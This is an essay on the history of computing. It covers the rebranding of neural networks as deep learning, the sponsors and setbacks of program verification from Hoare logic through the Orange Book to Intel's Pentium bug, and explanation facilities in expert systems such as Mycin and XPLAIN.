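Even if the correlation was real, it doesn't show that the words caused the rejections. Reviewers may have disliked the method itself, in which case a new title would not have helped. Papers on neural networks may also have been weaker on average, for example because the strongest students had moved to newer methods. To separate these explanations, someone would have to send reviewers the same paper under different titles.

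Reviewers had some reason to prefer alternatives such as support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best support vector machine in Simard and colleagues' comparison got about 60 wrong, or 0.6 percent. Their neural network got about 40 wrong, the best result then known. The difference was small, and they admit that people thought training a network took "arcane black magic". They published their result with "neural networks" in the title, though at a conference on document analysis.

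They attributed their success mainly to enlarging the training set and using a type of network suited to images. They enlarged the set by distorting the images to imitate the small, uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. They also noted that computers were about 30 times faster than in similar experiments eight years earlier, so they could run through the training data hundreds of times.

### "Deep learning"

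Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto soon after the 1986 paper, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in missile defense. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small program he led on neural computation and perception, which gave a scattered group of researchers a patient sponsor when the subject was unpopular.

"Deep learning" came into wide use from about 2006 and refers to the many layers between a network's input and output. This was more than renaming, because the name came with a new technique. Researchers first trained the layers one at a time on unlabeled data, so that each layer learned to represent patterns in the output of the one below, and then trained the whole network on the task. They later found they could often skip the layer-by-layer stage, but they still called the work deep learning.

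Speech recognition was one of the new networks' first big successes. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a transcription system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Both companies already had working speech products, so they could compare the new method directly with the old one and had little reason to care what it was called.

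In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, in the ImageNet image recognition competition. It greatly outperformed every other entry, including programs that specialists had refined for years. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which provided cheap parallel computing. The competition scored everyone on the same images, much as DARPA had scored speech groups on the same recordings, so a team of three with an unpopular method could win on its results.

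Haigh writes that, until recently, people were more likely to promote neural networks as "machine learning", "deep learning" or "big data" than as AI. He attributes this to the stigma left by the AI winter and the continued dominance of symbolic methods in AI societies. The second reason has better support. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee and found few who were interested. They had their own conferences by then, and during the 2010s NIPS grew much larger than the AAAI's meeting.

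The stigma can't have worried everyone. In the same year, IBM's Watson beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by finding phrases statistically similar to the clues. IBM advertised Watson as artificial intelligence, though it had never called Jelinek's statistical work AI.

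## What happened to program verification?

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets its specification. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory worked on it alongside AI, with money from the same sponsor. American agencies worried about computer security then became its main backers. For a few years they expected companies to sell them systems with proofs, but few did. The methods survived, and chip makers adopted them after an expensive mistake in 1994. The field mostly kept its name.

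### Proving a loop correct

A claim in program verification has the form {P} program {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before the program runs, and the program stops, then condition Q holds afterwards. P and Q together are the specification. In 1969, the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare published rules for deriving such claims, building on a method Robert Floyd had described in 1967.

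This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

Let P be "n is a whole number and n ≥ 0", and let Q be "s = n(n+1)/2". If n is 4, the loop runs four times and s becomes 1, 3, 6 and then 10, which is 4 × 5 / 2. That test doesn't show whether the loop works for n = 5, whereas a proof covers every n that satisfies P.

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program is about to test whether i < n. Here the invariant is "s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n".

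1. It is true at the start. Both s and i are 0, so the formula holds, and P guarantees that 0 ≤ n.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. The pass raises i to i + 1 and adds this new value to s, so s becomes i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was less than n and both are whole numbers, i + 1 is at most n.
3. It gives Q at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. The invariant says that i ≤ n, so i must equal n, and therefore s = n(n+1)/2.

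The program does stop, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop ends when it reaches zero.

A mistake in the program makes one of these steps fail. If the programmer had written "while i ≤ n", the loop would run once more after i reached n, and i would become n + 1, which breaks step 2. A mistake in the specification has a similar effect. If P allowed negative numbers, for n = −3 the program would leave s at 0 while the formula gives 3.

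Finding the invariant takes some thought, but the rest is routine algebra that a computer can do. *Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy, 1973) describes a Stanford program that worked this way. The user supplied a Pascal program with an invariant attached to each loop. The computer used Hoare's rules to work out what else had to be true for the program to be correct, and an automatic theorem prover tried to prove it.

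### Beside AI at Stanford

NASA paid for Stanford's research on program verification from December 1970 to April 1973. McCarthy had argued since the early 1960s that mathematicians should study programs, and had built the first program for checking formal proofs. Some of the Stanford results appeared as AI research. Zohar Manna published a paper on program correctness in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970, and he and Shmuel Katz presented another at the international AI conference in 1973.

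By 1978 ARPA was sponsoring program verification. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence and Foundations of Programming* (McCarthy, Binford and colleagues, 1978) describes five projects under one ARPA contract. One was program verification, which had its own staff and aimed to make compilers, operating systems and control systems more reliable. Another was basic AI research, whose members were trying to express knowledge in formal logic and expected the same logic to help with proofs about programs.

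The verification group had a working verifier for nearly all of Pascal, and two other sites on ARPA's network were trying it out. A second program, Runcheck, looked for common errors with little help from the user. Both relied on a new technique by Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen that lets several small theorem provers cooperate. One prover might handle only arithmetic and another only lists. The first can deduce i = n from i ≤ n and n ≤ i and pass this on, and the second can then deduce that item i of a list is the same as item n. The group correctly predicted that the technique would be useful well beyond verification, and many automatic provers still work this way.

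These researchers had no obvious reason to call their work AI or to avoid the label, because ARPA supported both AI and program verification under their own names. Verification may even have been easier to defend than AI after Congress limited military research, because the group was following the Defense Department's requirements for a new programming language very closely and could point to a practical use.

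### Who would read the proofs?

The first famous attack on program verification came in May 1979, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was "bound to fail" because it misunderstood mathematics. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, restated it, generalized it and used the result. A proof alone is not enough, since even a flawed one can be accepted for years. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors suffice for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. More recently, American and Japanese topologists had reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Belief shifted toward the Americans only when a third group agreed with them.

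They argued that proofs about programs would never get this kind of attention because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read. People could only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all." They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

Some practitioners were delighted with the article. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager at a Philadelphia services company, wrote that it had explained why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. He had been a member of the society that published it since 1973, and this was the first article in the society's magazine that he had enjoyed.

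The argument about readers has a fairly good answer. McCarthy (1989) points out in an unfinished draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, that researchers had always expected the proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand, which is why they wanted computers to do it. We then have to trust the checker, but everyone can use the same one, so it is worth a lot of human effort to make sure it works. A community can examine one checker the way mathematicians examine a theorem, without reading every proof it accepts.

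Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later note on the letter, he complains that the three critics had compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he admits there were "quite a few" of those. The critics' other point, that programs change and specifications are complicated, was harder to answer, and the field's next sponsor soon ran into both problems.

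### A sponsor with secrets

In the 1960s computers began to serve several users at once, and the military worried that a user without clearance could read classified files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces how this worry led to verification. "Tiger teams" that tried to break into existing systems always seemed to succeed, even after programmers had spent millions of dollars on repairs. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure systems was costing the service $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program.

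Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, thought that testing could never prove a system secure, because a failed break-in might only mean that the team lacked imagination. He wanted to put all the security functions into a kernel, a small core that handles every request for data. If the kernel was small enough, someone could prove it correct. An early demonstration version had about 1,000 instructions.

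During the 1970s, government agencies responsible for secure computing gave a series of grants to SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute. SRI's main tool for automating proofs was a theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also funded computer security but did not let researchers name it as their sponsor. Acknowledgments in papers from these years therefore don't always show who funded the work.

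This money could disappear too, as the Air Force program's funding suddenly did in 1976. Stephen Walker, who managed ARPA's security research, kept several projects alive, and after moving to the Office of the Secretary of Defense he started a broader Computer Security Initiative in 1978. In 1980 he said that the initiative's main effort in developing technology was supporting verification. *DoD Computer Security Evaluation Center* (Claytor, 1981), a memorandum by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made the NSA's director responsible for judging the security of the department's computers. A progress report filed with the memorandum lists verification as one of three main lines of research.

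### What "secure" meant

A proof of security needs a definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, wrote the one that most people used. It has two main rules:

- **No read up.** A user with a secret clearance can read secret, confidential and unclassified files, but not top-secret ones.
- **No write down.** A program that can read a secret file cannot write to a confidential or unclassified one.

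The second rule guards against programs with a hidden purpose. Suppose a spy has altered a text editor used by an officer with a top-secret clearance. The editor can read any file the officer can. Without the second rule, it could copy those files into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. The rule has the kernel block that copy, whatever code is hidden in the editor.

The proof works like the one for the loop, with the rules as the invariant. If they hold at the start, and every change the kernel allows preserves them, no sequence of requests can break them.

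Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages printing has to handle documents at every level, so designers excused it from the second rule and had to show separately that it was trustworthy. Information could also leak by routes the model left out. For example, a system usually stops anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A program with top-secret access can open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An uncleared program receives the message by trying to change the file and seeing whether the attempt fails. Designers could slow such channels but could not eliminate all of them.

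The rules could also make a system miserable to use. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls ADEPT-50, an earlier Pentagon system with a similar policy. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, so only people with access to all those files could see the new one. Users sometimes closed a file they had just written and could not open it again.

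Most importantly, the two rules protect only secrecy. They let a program working at the confidential level write to a top-secret file, because this moves information up, even if the program fills the file with nonsense. Banks had no system of clearances, and they cared more about preventing unauthorized changes than about preventing disclosure. Researchers had learned to prove secrecy because their sponsor prioritized it, but the largest group of possible civilian customers wanted a different property.

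### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, which everyone called the Orange Book after its cover. The hope was that companies would build secure products for the general market and submit them to a center at the NSA for evaluation. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the number of evaluations that the center completed each year. These are the totals for 1984 to 1998, and they include repeat evaluations of the same product:

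| Class | What set it apart | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits a model of security | 4 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| C2 | Users decide who sees their files, and the system keeps records | 32 |
| C1 | A weaker version of C2 | 1 |

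An A1 proof covered only the design. The vendor had to show that a written specification of the system obeyed the security model, but did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. An early draft included a higher class, A2, for proofs about the program itself, but the final version omitted it because the work was too slow. On one project, trained specialists using a verifier called Gypsy verified two to six lines of code per working day. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work. Digital Equipment Corporation later built a security kernel of almost 50,000 statements. At the Gypsy project's pace, one person would have needed roughly 35 to 110 years to verify it.

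This compromise disgusted Boyer and Moore, who in 1985 called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" because verifying a design proves nothing about a program that someone else wrote. Peter Neumann of SRI thought it was sensible. He argued that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. He also doubted that anyone could prove a whole system from top to bottom, because the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time they finished.

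Neumann was right about where to look first, but the early projects support Boyer and Moore's fears. On systems such as Autodin II, a military network that the government canceled in 1982, one group at the System Development Corporation wrote the formal specification while another wrote the program. The programmers finished first and changed things as they went. The specifiers ended up deriving theirs from the finished code, so the specification could hardly check the design. The company did much better with Blacker, a set of network security devices. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the specifiers read the code. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after work began.

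Official support also did some damage. Vendors had to use verification tools from an approved list, and the tools had to run on Multics, an operating system for large shared computers, just as users were moving to separate workstations. The government also restricted exports of the tools. Walker compared the approved tools to oak trees strangled by vines. The center's own *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (Mayer and Lu, 1989) described verification systems as not yet "production quality tools", although vendors had needed one for every A1 system for nearly six years.

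### Few buyers

The first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new model, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and the company gave up on formal proofs.

DEC's kernel, canceled in 1990, is a sadder case because by most accounts it was good. DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full testing with customers did not begin until late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, many customers had moved to workstations, and export rules would have made foreign sales difficult.

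MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so the products were expensive and out of date when they arrived. Government buyers asked for high security, then waived the requirement to get something cheaper and newer. This kept sales low, which raised the price of each copy. The critics of 1979 had argued that programs change too quickly for proofs to keep up, and the A1 market is better evidence for that claim than anything in their article.

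The center then lowered its aims and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations increased, but at levels that required no proofs. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. In 2014 the American office that had inherited the work announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good and that formal models of the military's rules were a dead end. He was the manager who canceled DEC's kernel, so he had reason to think the market was hopeless, but the table supports him. However, he was judging a government standard, whose failure did not end verification. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that by the mid-1990s the lead was passing from security to systems whose failure could injure people, and that Europe was playing a much larger part.

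### Fetzer and VIPER

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. He reasoned that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience.

The loop illustrates his point. On a computer whose largest whole number is 32,767, it works for every n up to 255. At n = 256 the sum should be 32,896, which is too large to fit, so the answer comes out wrong. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large. A more careful verifier would add "n ≤ 255" to P, but a faulty chip could still produce a wrong answer.

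Ten researchers sent the magazine a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone had promised absolute certainty. Fetzer compared the researchers to religious zealots. The editor replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had been through four rounds of revision.

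The logician Jon Barwise was calmer. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* quotes Hoare's claim that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal everything that will happen when it runs. So Fetzer was attacking something that a founder of the field had said, even if most of its members no longer believed it. But Barwise saw the same problem in all applied mathematics, which deals with a model of the world and gives results only as good as the match between the two. Engineers face this philosophical problem with I-beams and bridges, and they still do the calculations. Computers match their models unusually well because people design them to.

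Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, remembers the article as also saying that the US government should stop funding verification. In his reply to the ten researchers, Fetzer denied that he considered verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform. His article probably cost the field little money, since SCOMP and DEC's kernel had trouble finding buyers for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

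Both sides cited Avra Cohn's work at Cambridge University on the VIPER microprocessor. A British defense laboratory had designed VIPER for uses where a failure could kill people. Cohn used a computer to check proofs connecting a specification of the chip to more detailed descriptions of it. The proofs did not reach down to the circuits, and she warned that they could only be about a model. The publicity for VIPER was less careful. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that it had exaggerated what had been proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no court decided what counts as a proof.

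### Intel's division error

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip found each part of an answer by looking it up in a table, and five entries were wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Most people would never have noticed, but Intel had to offer replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

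Intel's competitor AMD was developing its own processor and brought in Moore and his colleagues to check the division method. They proved it correct with ACL2, a successor to the theorem prover that SRI had used for its security research in the 1970s. Intel built up its own verification staff. Chip makers also adopted model checking, in which a computer automatically explores every state a design can reach, so nobody has to think of an invariant.

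Division suited verification better than military operating systems did. An industry standard already defined the right answer as the exact result rounded in a particular way, and the circuit was small compared with an operating system. Chips were also hard to correct after they were sold. A company sold millions of them, so the cost of a proof per copy was tiny, whereas Honeywell had to recover the cost of its proof from fewer than 30 sales.

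### Name, sponsor or usefulness?

Names seem to have mattered least in program verification. Researchers went on saying "verification" whether ARPA, the NSA or a chip maker was paying. The word "formal" did put some people off. In *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, Haigh recalls a story from Cliff Jones, who taught him at Manchester. Jones's publisher had warned him that putting "formal" in the title of his 1980 book on software development would halve its sales, so he used "rigorous" instead, and "systematic" for the sequel. This is a secondhand memory of a publisher's guess, and it concerns readers rather than funders. The VIPER dispute suggests that the stronger word "proof" could also help sell a product, since Charter thought the claim of proof was important enough to sue over.

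The change of sponsor mattered much more than the change of name. Security agencies paid for people and tools through the 1970s and 1980s, when few companies would have done so. Verification therefore had other sources of money when AI budgets fell after 1987. The agencies also narrowed the work toward keeping data secret rather than accurate, and toward verifying designs rather than programs.

When the market for A1 systems failed to appear, verification researchers needed customers who would benefit from their work. Intel's mistake made those customers easy to find. A sponsor had preserved the researchers' skills, but the skills lasted beyond what the sponsor could support because they were useful to customers. This was partly luck, since chip makers would probably have adopted proof more slowly if the Pentium's table had been correct.

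### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Researchers did eventually verify whole programs. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research center, finished verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Class A2 would have required this kind of result. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly two lines of code per person per working day, which was no faster than with Gypsy. DARPA later paid for seL4's use in an unmanned helicopter.

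AI is now removing this obstacle. As of 2026, AI systems can write long proofs about mathematics and programs in languages such as Lean. A small program checks every step, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. When a program changes, an AI system can try to repair the proof, which weakens the old complaint that vendors are always several versions ahead. Some funders now support this work as alignment research.

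The checker can't verify that the specification matches what people want. Ladkin gives the extreme case of a specification with no requirements, which every program satisfies. Less obvious gaps are more dangerous. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. If an AI system writes the program, the proof and the specification, someone still has to notice that this requirement is missing.

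Security researchers had a similar argument in 1985. John McLean described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by reducing every user and file to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, so hardly anyone would want to buy such a system, yet McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's main theorem still held for it. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the Bell-LaPadula model.

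McCarthy's 1989 draft gives a useful example of a program that acts in the world, one that helps control landings at an airport. One kind of specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, for example that it never clears a plane to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another kind requires that the planes land safely. To prove that, we would also need a theory of the sensors, the radio, the aircraft and whether pilots obey instructions.

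For an AI assistant, both kinds are hard to write. Its developers want it to behave as its users intend, but nobody has turned that into a condition that could replace Q. Verifying the code that runs a neural network would only show that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. The answers depend on billions of weights learned in training, and no document lists the right answer to every request. Developers can still prove narrower properties of the software around the model. For example, they could prove that it never deletes a file without a person's approval, if they first defined "approval".

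## What happened to expert systems that could explain themselves?

Some expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could explain their advice by displaying the rules behind it. Researchers found that these displays left out the reasons for the rules, and in the 1980s they built systems that also recorded them. DARPA funded one of the most ambitious of these systems until about 1993, under a name that included "expert systems". The researchers then moved into neighboring fields. They had lost a sponsor, and explanation had become a different problem because the new statistical programs had no readable rules to display. DARPA returned to the subject in 2017 under the name "explainable AI".

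### WHY and HOW

Mycin, the Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, got its explanation facility from a debugging tool. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, the project's 1984 history, describes this in the chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote Mycin for his dissertation, had added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule that had led the program to ask its latest question. The rule was displayed in Lisp code, and the group realized that doctors could use the command too if the display were in English. Randall Davis, another Stanford student, then expanded RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW.

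Translating the rules was fairly easy, because their authors had built them all from a library of 60 components. Each component had an English template with blanks to fill in, so a new rule did not need its own explanatory text.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about an unidentified organism. After 14 other questions, Mycin asked whether the patient had caught the infection in a hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program displayed Rule 37, which has four conditions:

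- The organism is gram-negative, meaning that it gives a particular result in a standard staining test.
- It is rod-shaped.
- It can grow with or without oxygen.
- The patient did not catch the infection in a hospital.

If all four conditions hold, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The display separated the three conditions Mycin had already established from the fourth, the subject of its current question.

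The user typed WHY again. The program answered that it needed the organism's family to identify the organism, and displayed Rule 3, which connects the two. The user could also type HOW to see how Mycin had established a condition. For the condition about oxygen, it cited Rule 27, which had given evidence of 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

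These answers came from a record called the history tree. Each entry recorded a goal, such as finding the organism's family, along with the rules Mycin had tried and whether each had succeeded. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding it became a new goal lower in the tree. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. Mycin could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting which condition had failed.

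Mycin explained a diagnosis by displaying the rules and records that had produced it, so its account of its own steps was accurate even if the diagnosis was wrong.

### What physicians wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked doctors what a computer consultant should be able to do. They received questionnaires from 85 physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. They also wrote to 149 other physicians on the Stanford faculty or affiliated with it, and 61 replied. The 146 doctors rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the averages:

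| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

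The doctors ranked explanation first among the 15 requirements and did not insist on perfect accuracy. These answers are consistent, since a doctor who expects occasional mistakes needs a way to notice them. The course raised the average rating across all the requirements from 0.44 to 0.72, though only half the participants filled in the second questionnaire.

The survey measured what doctors said they wanted, and 46 percent of them had no experience with computers. All the doctors had some connection with Stanford or its course. Teach and Shortliffe say in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently, but it is safer to rely on their footnote, where they admit that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country.

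In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2019), Shortliffe recalled that doctors used explanations less as they became comfortable with a program, but still wanted to know that explanations were available. He was drawing on experience rather than measurement, but his account suggests that counting how often people ask for explanations would underestimate their value.

### The reasons missing from the rules

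William Clancey, who had helped build Mycin's explanation facility, tried to use the system's rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, Guidon, worked badly, and he set out to discover why. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. Mycin could apply the rule correctly without this information, so nobody had included it, and a student who asked why the rule was right could only see the rule again.

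Some rules included conditions for non-medical reasons. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition stopped the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student reading the rule might easily conclude that alcoholism affects infections differently after 17.

The order of Mycin's questions could mislead students too. A good doctor might ask about steroids before alcoholism because one diagnosis is more urgent or more likely. Mycin tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which depended on when someone had typed them in. HOW and WHY could show the order but not justify it, because often there was no medical reason for it.

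Clancey concluded that a teaching program needed three kinds of knowledge that the rules left out: the causes behind a rule, a classification of diseases and symptoms, and a strategy for deciding what to investigate next. Mycin's knowledge base lacked even basic classifications, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

He wrote a small program to supply some of the causes by restating the conditions in Mycin's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it explained that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat, and the organisms in them, into their lungs, and that alcoholism makes them more vulnerable to infection.

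The experts were not always much better than Mycin at justifying rules. When Clancey asked physicians why they followed a rule, they often couldn't say, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. He also found that a useful explanation can be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, even though biologists had discredited this explanation.

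Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that the added reasons only helped people to interpret why someone had written a rule and to improve it later. In the 1970s he had thought of them as objective documentation of why the rule was correct.

### XPLAIN

William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT. He worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that can be poisonous at only slightly more than the helpful dose. In the spring of 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud. He answered the questions himself and recorded the sessions.

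*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) sorts the questions users asked in trials of the program into three types. Some users asked how the program calculated something, some asked why its advice made sense, and some did not understand the program's own questions. One of this last group was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was steadily abnormal. The trials were informal and Swartout did no statistical analysis, so we don't know how common each type was.

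The existing program could answer only the first type. If a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, it correctly replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium, but it gave no medical reason.

Swartout's solution was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the dosing program and keep a record of its decisions. It worked like this:

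1. Swartout supplied medical facts. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over the job of setting its rhythm, and so does digitalis. The result can be a fatal disturbance called ventricular fibrillation.
2. He also supplied general principles of treatment. One said that if a finding and a drug can both cause the same danger, and the patient has that finding, the program should reduce the dose.
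3. XPLAIN searched the facts for everything that fit the principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, among others, and wrote instructions for each.
4. It stored the principle and the matching facts alongside the instructions. When a user asked why, it turned this record into English.

The new dosing program multiplied one patient's dose by 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20, because the patient's calcium level of 13 was above the program's threshold of 11. It could explain that calcium and digitalis endanger the heart in the same way, but presumably not why the number was 0.8 rather than 0.7, because the developer had to supply such constants to XPLAIN.

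Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing the heart's sensitivity to digitalis, but myxedema did not fit XPLAIN's principle. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the program should have adjusted its estimate of how quickly the drug leaves the body. The old explanation facility had described the faulty step accurately, but only a reader who already knew the medicine could have found the mistake from that description.

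Swartout printed the old and new explanations for comparison, but he did not test whether doctors made better decisions with them. A 1995 experiment supports his emphasis on reasons. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson asked 20 practicing auditors to evaluate a simulated expert system's advice. Explanations that justified the advice changed the auditors' attitudes more than a trace of the rules or a description of the strategy did. The sample was small, and an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice is useful only if the advice is good.

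### Answering a follow-up question

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where the Explainable Expert Systems project extended his approach to other subjects. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put "fidelity" first among their requirements, meaning that an explanation had to reflect the knowledge and reasoning the system used. They ruled out text that a programmer had written in advance, because the program might change while the text stayed the same.

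They also wanted users to be able to say when they did not understand an explanation. One of the project's systems advised Lisp programmers to replace one command with another that could do more. It planned its explanation as a set of goals, such as persuading the user to make the change, and chose a way to achieve each one. If its record of what the user knew did not include the term "generalized variable", it added a definition. Because it kept the plan, it could interpret a follow-up question and try a different explanation.

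The team used the same framework to build systems that dealt with faults in a space station, faults in computer networks and treatment in cardiac intensive care. Many of the explanation strategies carried over from one subject to the next. But people still had to supply the medical or engineering knowledge, including reasons that ordinary expert systems didn't need. Supplying those reasons added work to the most expensive part of building an expert system.

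### Checking for conflicts and gaps

Explanations helped people find mistakes one case at a time. With Davis's Teiresias program, an expert who disagreed with one of Mycin's diagnoses could use the explanations to trace it to the faulty rule and correct the rule. If a new rule lacked a condition that similar rules usually had, Teiresias also suggested adding it.

Other researchers tried to find mistakes before anyone ran the program. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes a checker for Oncocin, a Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment. The checker grouped the rules that set the same value in the same circumstances, made a table of every combination of their conditions, and marked which rules applied to each.

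In one example, the rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts were good enough, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after heavy radiation. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations. In one combination, two rules gave different doses. In another, two rules gave the same dose, so they would conflict if someone later changed only one of them. Two combinations had no rule. For one of these, the program that checked the rules wrote out the missing rule in English and left the dose blank for the cancer specialist to fill in.

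The checker found real omissions while the team was building Oncocin, and both the programmers and the specialists preferred its tables to a list of rules. It also proposed rules for combinations that made no medical sense, so a person had to review its suggestions. The method gets harder to use as the number of conditions grows, since ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations.

Lockheed built a similar program for its own expert systems. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* reports that the program also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules. By the late 1980s the subject had its own workshops, including one at the AAAI's 1988 conference. Researchers borrowed their vocabulary from software engineering. A review, *Expert System Verification and Validation*, defines verification as "building the system right". Validation meant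 checking that it was the right system to build.

Rule checkers were much better at verifying that rules were consistent and complete than at detecting wrong ones. If a specialist had entered one dose for every combination but every dose was twice what it should have been, the checker would have found no conflicts or gaps. As with the proofs of military operating systems, someone still had to know the correct answer. The technique survived without much attention, and vendors of business-rules software still offer checks for overlapping and missing rules.

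### Who paid, and when it ended

Several agencies had supported this research. The title page of Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977) lists ARPA, the National Institutes of Health and a federal bureau for health services research. The National Institutes of Health also paid for XPLAIN. Clancey's 1981 report on Mycin's rules, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, lists $396,325 from an Office of Naval Research program on training, and the Navy had a use for tutoring programs whether or not expert systems were in fashion.

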